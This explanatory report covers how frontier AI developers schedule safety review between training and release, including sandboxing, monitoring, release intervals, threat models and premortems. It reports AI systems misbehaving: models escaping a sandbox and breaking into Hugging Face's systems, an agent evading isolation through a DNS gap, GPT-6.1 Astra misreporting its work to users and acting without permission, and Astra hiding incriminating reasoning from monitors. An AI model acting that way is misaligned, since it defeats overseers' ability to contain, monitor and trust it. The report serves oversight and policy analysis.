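# From trained model to public release: how frontier AI developers plan deployment and fit safety review into it

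## The steps between training and public release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They usually take weeks or months after training ends to test a new model, use it internally, give outside testers access, decide whether to release it, and open access in stages. At several points, someone must decide whether the model can move forward, based on a safety review, which examines the test results and the safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that reduces harm from a model, such as refusal training, a classifier (an automatic filter) that blocks dangerous requests, monitoring, or a limit on who gets access.

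### Training and checkpoints

Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, mostly by predicting how a text continues. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes aligning its models to human preferences during post-training, red-teaming the resulting models (deliberately trying to make them fail) and adding product-level measures such as monitoring.

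Developers have to add some safeguards earlier than others. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, places two kinds inside the model (filtering the pre-training data, and post-training techniques) and two around it (monitoring and access control). A developer that finds a dangerous ability a week before launch can still narrow access or monitor more closely, but would have to repeat pre-training to filter the data.

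A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at one point in training. Developers save many checkpoints, and testers always examine a particular one. If training continues during testing, customers may get a different version from the one the testers examined.

A rule that sets a minimum testing period must specify which checkpoint starts the clock. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a personal proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests such a period before a developer may use a new model internally. The clock could start at the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the version the developer ends up using. An early start causes little delay, but the evidence may then concern a weaker model. A late start produces evidence that fits the model but leaves it unused during testing. In annawang's preferred version,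 each checkpoint has its own clock, which starts when the developer files a fingerprint of the exact weights (the numbers that make up the model) with an auditor. Training may continue during the wait. According to annawang, a rule that also froze training would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

### From candidate to customer

The usual sequence begins with a candidate checkpoint, a version of the model that looks good enough to release or build on. Staff then run tests that broadly cover whether it has abilities that could do severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon, and how it behaves, including whether it stays within the limits people set for it.

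OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes two stages of assessment for dangerous abilities. OpenAI first runs evaluations that can be done at scale and that measure proxies for the ability. A result at or above a preset level indicates that the model may have reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI then makes a judgement using slower and more expensive evidence, such as red-teaming by human experts and tests by third parties. It treats a single round of elicitation (the effort to draw out a model's full ability) as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques may later get more out of the same model. The tested version may also deliberately differ from the product. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that evaluators often work with "helpful-only"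 variants, which lack the guardrails of the public version.

Internal deployment comes next, or runs alongside. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Employees use the model for real work, especially writing code and doing AI research. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some to stay internal for their whole service life, so internal deployment may not lead to a product.

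Outside testers also examine the model before the developer decides whether to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Approval often gives access only to a few partners or vetted users. General availability, when any customer can use the model, may follow much later or not at all. Anthropic announced its model Mythos in 2026 without a general release, saying that the model's hacking ability made one too dangerous. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, notes that some people doubted the danger, while the firms that joined Anthropic's project to patch the flaws Mythos had found seemed to take it seriously.

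In practice, these steps overlap and repeat, mainly because post-training continues during testing. When a tester reports a weakness, the developer trains against it or adds a filter, and then someone has to test the changed model. For example, OpenAI reported that more than 70 outside experts helped assess the risks of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and that the company built tests from the weaknesses of earlier checkpoints to understand later ones. Safeguards go through a similar cycle. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers put mitigations in place and then check how well they work.

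By late 2026, some testing had moved to well before any release candidate existed. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training". (Alignment means making a model behave as its developer intends and remain responsive to human oversight.) At that date, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and evaluated at smaller scale. It was using test results to decide whether training could continue.

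ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four independent assessors will get access to OpenAI's checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, the research organisation METR, will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, according to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Because these steps repeat, test results also go out of date. Under OpenAI's governance framework, when the company accepts the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards), it writes down why and lists the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. More post-training is an obvious candidate.

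### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the most explicit account of a release pipeline from a developer. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

The scheme came out of a failure in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. None of the versions involved was available to the public, so checks made only at release would have missed the event.

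OpenAI combines four kinds of protection so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, lists them as alignment; security and sandboxing, which restrict the files, tools and networks a model can reach; safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions; and monitoring with a response. Their relative importance changes from stage to stage.

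| Stage | Where the model works | Checks before entry | Protections that carry most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In sandboxes, with no live internet during frontier training | | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Outside the sandbox, on employees' practical work | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
| External deployment | With people and organisations at large | Wider safety tests, automated attacks, third-party tests for the most capable models | Alignment, classifiers, investigation after the fact |

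During research, nobody yet knows how well the model is aligned, so OpenAI isolates it. The model runs in a sandbox with few privileges, a virtual machine separates its work from the host computer, and the whole cluster is cut off from the internet. 日本時事新聞 gives three reasons for being this strict so early. The models have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them in far larger set-ups than customers do, in one case with 10,000 agents working on a single mathematical problem. Training also produces huge numbers of actions that nobody reads individually.

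OpenAI's account of an incident on 20 September shows how the layers work together. An agent in a training run got around the environment's isolation through a gap in its handling of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

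OpenAI has since described a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide to give the order. If a model reaches the internet, OpenAI now stops the work automatically.

Internal deployment removes most of the model's isolation. The model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, so OpenAI relies on the model's alignment, on classifiers configured as they are for the public, and on monitoring of everything the model produces. External deployment brings far more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. At this stage OpenAI adds AI agents and human investigators to look for misuse across many accounts after it happens, which a filter checking one request at a time cannot do.

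It is less clear how binding the reviews are. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determinations made at each stage, but does not promise that it always will. The governance framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers models deployed externally but only "in some cases" those used internally. The three-stage scheme, which is company policy, goes further than the framework.

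### The documents

Four kinds of document recur in any account of this interval.

A safety framework is a developer's standing rules for which safeguards a model needs at each capability threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

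A system card appears with a particular model and reports its tests and safeguards.

A risk report sets out how much risk a developer believes its models pose with safeguards in place. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the model report it prepares under EU rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise this report if post-training changes a model's capabilities.

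A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, a form borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. It also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so what exists now is less rigorous.

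### What review costs

A developer that takes time for safety review may lose its lead to one that does not. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". In August it reported that securing its training systems had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It said monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards that would let developers be careful without losing ground. They cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's September pause, Anews reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI paused without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to anything comparable, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια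 και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. A company has an interest in saying that its own caution set it back, particularly when it is asking for rules that would bind its rivals, but there is little doubt that pausing puts a developer at a disadvantage.

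The effect of a delay depends on when it happens. A developer that delays external deployment loses sales and customers, but its own researchers can keep using the model. Delaying internal deployment keeps the model from those researchers too. Stix and colleagues argue that internal use offers the larger benefit, because a company that automates its own AI research can pull further ahead of its competitors. The pressure to hurry may therefore be strongest before internal deployment, which the public cannot see.

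The opposite charge is that developers already cut testing short to save time. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and they concern the same months in which OpenAI described its own pauses as costly.

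## How long the interval is and what sets its length

The interval between training and release is hard to estimate more precisely than weeks or months, because developers rarely publish the dates. Even Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, gives only that range. The length also depends on whether the interval is measured from the end of pre-training, the final checkpoint or the first internal use. These can be months apart, and developers don't always say which they mean.

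### When to start counting

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022. OpenAI released the model about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. August was probably the end of pre-training, because OpenAI also describes improving the model after that date and distinguishes an early fine-tuned version from the one it launched. It ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release. Seven months therefore overstates how long OpenAI tested GPT-4, because much of the work in that period was not testing, while four days leaves out the tests it had already run on similar versions.

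The dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are vaguer. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison calculated that this period began around January 2024, which would put its end around April. Anthropic released the model in June 2024 and an upgrade under the same name in October. Amodei did not say which version he meant or whether he was counting post-training. The interval was two to five months for the June version and six to nine for the October one. If training filled the whole period he gave, the lower figure in each range is correct.

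For GPT-5.5, the starting date comes from a leaked memo. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relays a 24 March 2026 report from The Information that OpenAI had finished pre-training a model codenamed Spud. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Some Nvidia employees had already tested it for several weeks, so pre-training had probably ended some time before the memo leaked.

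Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that staff first got access to an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review. Selected partners got access 42 days later, on 7 April. Their version was different, since Anthropic ran most of its published evaluations on a later, final snapshot. Anthropic released a safer Mythos-class model in June, but that was a later model, so its release date doesn't mark the end of the interval for Mythos Preview.

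OpenAI has not published the date on which its staff first used GPT-6 Astra. Its product announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the date only as "weeks before launch". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that OpenAI had internal evaluation results for Astra by 7 August 2026, so a testable version existed at least 27 days before the launch on 3 September. Part of those 27 days was a deliberate delay to strengthen safeguards. At launch, OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised paying ChatGPT customers access "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports.

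| Model | Count starts | Count ends | Days | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished, August 2022 | Release, 14 March 2023 | 195–225 | Self-reported; that this means pre-training is inferred |
| GPT-4, launch version | Internal adversarial test, 10 March 2023 | Release, 14 March 2023 | 4 | Self-reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Training, about January to April 2024 | Release, June 2024 | 2–5 months | Inferred from Amodei's remark |
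| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | Same remark | Release, October 2024 | 6–9 months | Inferred; Amodei may have meant only the first version |
| GPT-5.5 | Pre-training finished by 24 March 2026 | Release, 23 April 2026 | 30 or more | Press report of an internal memo |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | Limited release, 7 April 2026 | 42 | Self-reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal test results, by 7 August 2026 | Limited release, 3 September 2026 | 27 or more | Self-reported; start inferred |

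Only GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 have a starting date that plausibly refers to the end of pre-training. The interval was about 200 days for GPT-4 and more than 30 days for GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence that OpenAI has become much faster, because it covers only two models and one of the dates comes from a leak.

### What goes into a launch date

A developer sets a target release date well before it knows its test results. Shortly after pre-training finished, Altman told employees in the leaked memo to expect a "very strong model" in "a few weeks".

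Some of the remaining work takes a fairly predictable amount of time. A team can estimate the length of a planned post-training run from the computing power available, and the length of a set of evaluations from the number of tasks. It can also plan the training of classifiers and refusals, as well as serving capacity, the computing power needed to run the model for customers. A shortage of serving capacity can delay a launch by itself. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI needed more computing power before it could open Astra to more customers. For Spud, OpenAI found capacity by shutting down its video app Sora.

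Even predictable work can continue until just before release. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) describes benchmark figures that changed around Astra's launch. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model learns unfamiliar games and puzzles, and the published announcement gave 99.99%. OpenAI said such adjustments are normal because it always verifies results before publication. The changes suggest that OpenAI set the launch date before all of its results were final, but they don't show that safety testing was unfinished, because the benchmarks measured general ability.

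The time it takes to fix the problems that tests find is much harder to predict. Nobody knows beforehand how many there will be or whether the first attempt at a fix will work, and each fix that changes the model requires another round of tests. When OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August 2026, it made resuming conditional on having the right safeguards and gave no date.

Outside pressure adds no work and only pushes for an earlier date. A rival may be about to launch, customers may be waiting, or investors may want evidence of progress. Sullivan, a technology journalist, collected analysts' views for Fast Company in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026), which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic. One analyst, Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner, says that AI companies time their releases to protect market share, win business customers or shape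 investors' expectations. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### A worked schedule

Many of these tasks can run at the same time, so the launch date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. Suppose a developer finishes pre-training on day 0 and plans the work below. The durations are illustrative and don't come from any developer. Slack is the number of days a task can overrun without delaying the launch.

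| Task | Days | Has to wait for | Runs from day to day | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training up to a candidate | 21 | Nothing | 0–21 | 0 |
| Preparing serving capacity | 45 | Nothing | 0–45 | 13 |
| Alignment check, then internal use | 16 | Candidate | 21–37 | 2 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 18 | Candidate | 21–39 | 0 |
| Outside testing | 14 | Candidate | 21–35 | 4 |
| Training classifiers | 16 | Candidate | 21–37 | 2 |
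| Fixing what the tests found | 10 | Internal use, all tests, classifiers | 39–49 | 0 |
| Retesting the changed model | 5 | Fixes | 49–54 | 0 |
| Final review and decision | 4 | Retest | 54–58 | 0 |

These tasks would take 149 days if done one after another, but 58 days if done in parallel. The critical path consists of post-training (21 days), the tests for dangerous abilities (18), the fixes (10), the retest (5) and the final review (4).

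Shortening a task brings the launch forward only while the task stays on that path. If the developer halves the tests for dangerous abilities from 18 days to 9, it can launch only two days earlier, because internal use and the classifiers aren't finished until day 37. Giving the outside testers four more days would not delay the launch. Serving capacity can be 13 days late without delaying the launch, but if it is 20 days late, the launch moves back by a week.

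A failed fix delays the launch much more. If the problem is still there at the retest, the developer needs another 10 days to fix it and 5 to retest, which moves the launch from day 58 to day 73. Announcing a firm date before testing can therefore be misleading, because the company is assuming that one round of fixes will be enough.

The schedule also shows which work suffers when the launch date is fixed. Suppose the company has promised to launch on day 58, and the tests for dangerous abilities overrun by a week, ending on day 46. That leaves 12 days for fixing, retesting and the final review, which need 19. Unless the developer moves the date or opens access to fewer people at first, it has to shorten this remaining work, in which people check whether the fixes succeeded and decide what to do about the result. A company can therefore run every planned test in full and still have too little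 time to act on what it finds.

### How often developers release models

The time between releases is much easier to measure than the time each model spends in testing, because release dates are public. The most traceable count comes from a personal newsletter. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) listed 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven developers released between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. He excluded image and video models, counted models launched together on one day as a single release, and checked the dates against the developers' announcements.

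| Period | Releases, all seven developers | Average gap in days | Anthropic's average gap | OpenAI's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from 14 March | 8 | 38 | | |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 | 116 | 103 |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 | 55 | 52 |
| 2026, to 16 July | 23 | 8 | 29 | 35 |

Segreto warns that the industry-wide gap shrank largely because more companies began releasing frontier models, so the figures for individual companies are more informative. Anthropic's gap halved twice in two years and OpenAI's fell by about two thirds, while Google's widened in 2026. Some of the change was a one-time shift, as developers stopped saving improvements for one big yearly launch and began releasing them in smaller steps.

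Sullivan found that Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days from July to late September. OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. Sullivan's first-half interval for Anthropic is more than two weeks longer than Segreto's for roughly the same period. The most likely explanation is that they count different models as flagships.

Sullivan also found that the time between completely new flagships barely changed during 2026 at either company. The extra releases were mostly cheaper or more specialised versions of existing models. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which bring Astra's advances to faster, less expensive models. On the same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, which it said matched its flagship Claude Fable 5.1 on most tasks.

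Counts of models by country are even harder to interpret. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei's count of 16 models from ten Chinese companies in September 2026, and compares it with at least 10 to 12 from American developers. The American figure includes variants and "specialized reasoning sub-tiers", so it is a poor guide to how many new models needed a full safety review.

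### Competition and speed

Developers have a commercial reason to hurry, at least with customers who can switch easily. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a service that software teams use to send requests to many models. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports Vercel's finding that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch. By September 2026, almost 17% of teams were using models less than two weeks old. Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September, was the top model by spending in October.

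A developer that launches a month late could therefore miss the period when its model would have been most popular, if a rival launches in the meantime. This risk is greater with Vercel's customers than with others, because they build software, often use several models at once, and can switch easily. A large company that has built a model into its procedures has more reason to stay with it. Even in Vercel's data, 20% of teams were still using Haiku 4.5, from an older generation of Anthropic's models. Reporter.gr adds that demand for Anthropic's most expensive model was levelling off as users turned to cheaper alternatives. So some of the commercial pressure is to lower prices, which a developer can do without releasing its next flagship earlier.

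Governments add pressure too. According to NDTV, President Trump told American developers that they could not afford to slow down, mainly because of China.

Anthropic has used competition as an argument against pausing alone. In February 2026, it withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if it could no longer control them. Axios quotes its reasoning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones. That is plausible when a careful developer pauses and careless ones catch up. But every developer can say this about its rivals, and if they all act on it, nobody slows down. The argument also assumes that a pause would set a developer back a long way. OpenAI slowed Astra in August, launched it within four weeks, and still claimed to lead in software development, scientific research and cybersecurity.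 We can't tell from one case how far such a delay usually sets a developer back, but OpenAI's delay of a few weeks was clearly not ruinous.

A competitor's delay can also make it easier to wait. OpenAI dropped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after finding problems in internal tests. Zvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, wrote that "The release cycle has gotten too fast" and that Anthropic could now hold back too. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he proposed that Anthropic release no new top-level model until the end of the year unless OpenAI upgraded Astra or Sol or someone else caught up. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, according to his *AI #196*, so a pause on those terms would have lasted less than two months.

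### Whether faster releases mean less review

A developer can release models more often without shortening each review, because it can review several models at once. The average number under review equals the length of each review divided by the gap between releases. Claude Mythos Preview spent 42 days in internal use before its limited release. If every Anthropic model took that long, then at the 2024 gap of 116 days, Anthropic would have had a model in internal use about a third of the time (42/116 = 0.36). At the 2026 gap of 29 days, it would always have at least one, and two nearly half the time (42/29 = 1.45).

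Each model would still get its 42 days, but the company would have to do four times as many reviews a year. Each model would get less attention unless the company had four times as many reviewers, or tools to do the extra work. Nobody outside the companies can check this, since they don't publish how many hours they spend on each review.

The usual reply is that smaller steps need less new testing. If a model is barely more capable than one the developer has already examined, most of the earlier findings should still apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy builds in this idea by requiring the company to publish a discussion of what has changed when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report. Mythos Preview met that condition. Comparing new models with those in the last report, rather than with the most recent release, is sensible because a series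 of small steps could otherwise add up to a large one without ever triggering the requirement. But Anthropic itself judges what counts as significant.

OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, covering them in an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which it had published 19 days earlier. This seems reasonable for tests of dangerous abilities, because if Astra has already set the upper limit for the family, a cheaper, weaker model in that family is unlikely to exceed it.

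The reply is much weaker for how a model behaves. GPT-6.1 Astra was a small step by version number, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects: it was more often dishonest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A developer that had relied on the earlier model's alignment results would have missed both problems. Larger steps can also bring mixed results. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor.

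Reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior without making it much more capable, so a small gain in capability is poor evidence that the model still behaves as it did. A developer that releases models monthly can reasonably reuse some of its earlier capability results, particularly for a smaller version of a model it has already tested. But it has to repeat the alignment tests for every release, and it can't scale them down in proportion to the gain in capability.

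## Worst-case scenarios: how imagined harms become tests and release conditions

Before a developer can test a new model for severe harms, it has to decide which harms to look for. Past events are a limited guide because the worst of these harms have never happened. Staff and outside experts therefore imagine how the release could cause severe harm and work out what the model would contribute in each case. They write each case down as a threat model, which describes how a model's ability could lead to a specific harm, including the actor, the steps and the obstacles. The developer then tests whether the new model could contribute in that way. If it could, the developer holds back the release until certain safeguards work well enough.

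### From an imagined harm to a release condition

One worst-case scenario is that someone without specialist training uses a model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI has published enough about how it handles this risk for outsiders to follow most of the steps.

The developer first gathers people who know different parts of the problem, in this case scientists with laboratory experience, specialists in terrorism, engineers who know what the model can do, and product staff who know who will get access and with which tools. A virologist may not realise that the model will be able to browse the web, and an engineer may not know which parts of laboratory work usually go wrong.

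Together they list ways the release could cause harm. An entry like "terrorists use the model" is too vague to test, so they turn it into a threat model. In OpenAI's version, the actor is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. The steps run from the first idea through getting materials and doing the laboratory work to the attack. The obstacles include controls on materials and the novice's lack of practical skill.

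The experts then rank the threat models by severity and likelihood, often on a grid called a risk matrix. An attack of this kind would be among the most severe but also among the less likely. The ranking helps the developer decide how much time to spend on each harm, but not what to test.

The experts go through the path again and ask at each step how far the novice could get without the model. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots were widespread. A model that only repeats what was already in textbooks makes little difference. One that can work out why an experiment failed could matter much more, because a novice would normally need an experienced scientist for that.

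Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI can't measure this directly without letting novices try to make a weapon, so it relies on substitute tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that couldn't be found online. For each of the 52 procedures in the final set, they wrote three questions in which someone performs a step wrongly and the model has to find the mistake. Twelve other experts answered one question on each procedure, and the warning level is the 80th percentile of their scores.

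Because the test uses ordinary laboratory work, a high score doesn't prove that the model could help someone make a weapon. A low score is more informative, since a model that can't find mistakes in ordinary procedures is unlikely to guide a novice through harder ones. OpenAI similarly says in its governance framework that some evaluations can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but can't establish that it has.

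Last, the developer names the safeguards that must work to prevent the harm. For each way the harm could happen, OpenAI identifies a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and a level it has to reach. If the threat is malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model's refusals withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get past them), that monitoring will catch the users in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The release condition might then require classifiers to stop a set share of dangerous requests while red-teamers try to get around them. If the classifiers miss that target, the company has to improve them, restrict access or withhold the model.

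### Techniques for finding and analysing scenarios

Other industries have done this kind of work for decades. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at least as well as humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.) They selected ten, which they consider obvious to professional risk managers but insufficient for catastrophic AI risks unless companies also test the models themselves.

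In scenario analysis, a team describes several ways the future could develop, such as a rival publishing a similar model after the release, and looks for the risks in each. In a premortem, the team assumes that the plan has already gone badly wrong and works backwards to the reasons. Each member writes down reasons before anyone speaks, so that junior staff don't simply agree with their managers. A premortem is quick and needs no special training, but it produces only a list of possible reasons for failure.

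Fault trees and event trees add structure. A fault tree starts with the harm and splits it into causes, joined by "and" if all of them must occur and by "or" if one is enough. An event tree starts with an event, such as a model escaping its sandbox, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether that safeguard works.

A team can use either tree to calculate probabilities. Suppose a model does damage only if its isolation fails (a 1 in 100 chance) and monitoring then misses it (a 1 in 10 chance). If the two failures are independent, the chance of damage is 1 in 1,000. If there is also a 1 in 200 chance that a single configuration error disables both, the chance of damage rises to about 6 in 1,000, and a team that left out this shared cause would underestimate the risk by a factor of six. Koessler and Schuett think such trees may be too simplistic on their own, because AI catastrophes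 would involve interacting technical, economic and political causes as well as the failure of single components.

A bow-tie diagram puts the dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The team then adds the controls that should prevent the event and those that should limit the damage. The diagram makes it easy to spot a cause that no control covers, but it is less good at showing why an existing control might fail.

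System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, addresses that weakness. Analysts treat the company, its staff and its software as one system of controls, and look for ways each control could fail to have its intended effect even if nothing breaks. For example, a monitor may correctly raise an alarm that reaches someone who doesn't know enough to see why it matters. STPA takes far more work than a bow tie diagram, which may be why Koessler and Schuett "recommend" the bow tie but only "encourage" STPA.

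One of the methods they recommend most strongly is the Delphi technique, which collects estimates from a panel of experts. Usually, the experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This produces numerical estimates of likelihood when there is no record of past events, though experts who share a mistaken assumption will still agree on a wrong number.

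Neither premortems nor tabletop exercises are among the ten. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one while an organiser reveals events one at a time. This tests the organisation more than the model. OpenAI could use one to learn how long its staff take to order the shutdown of a research model, a delay that the 35-second shutdown time does not include.

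Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several techniques and to start before training. They cite a survey of 51 experts from AGI companies, academia and civil society, in which 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and 94% agreed that they should do so before training.

### Whether premortems work

According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The longer lists may have contained more correct reasons, but the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. The study therefore doesn't support what advocates of premortems often claim, that the method makes people 30% better at identifying what will go wrong. The psychologist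 Gary Klein, who described the standard premortem in 2007, reported the result as a 30% gain in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

Later experiments provide better support. Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did, whether or not they also listed its advantages. Lower confidence is useful only if the students were overconfident before, and the result doesn't show that they found the right problems.

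Gallop and Bischoff (2016) did look at the quality of the risks people found. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. A panel scored the answers. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that used a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they more often found the rare, serious problems that the original project had missed.

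Premortems may also introduce a bias. *Problems with Premortems* (2021), a research poster, reports that they reduce overconfidence but lead people to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. At an AI developer, this bias would produce a list made up mostly of threats from hostile governments and reckless rivals, with few entries about badly designed tests or ignored alarms. A facilitator could correct for this by asking specifically for mistakes the company might make.

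The case for using premortems before a release is therefore reasonable but modest. They take an hour or two, and the torpedo study suggests that they work better than brainstorming. But none of these studies involved an AI developer, and nobody has shown that the gain is 30%.

### How OpenAI chooses which harms to test for

A list of imagined harms soon becomes too long to test in full. OpenAI narrows it with five criteria, and gives a capability its closest attention only if the associated risk meets all of them:

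- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
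- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

In April 2025, three areas met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls these Tracked Categories, describes them as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", and tests for them before every deployment that the framework covers. Its Research Categories are capabilities that might lead to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria, and OpenAI says it is still developing threat models and tests for them. It removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through rules on use and investigations of misuse.

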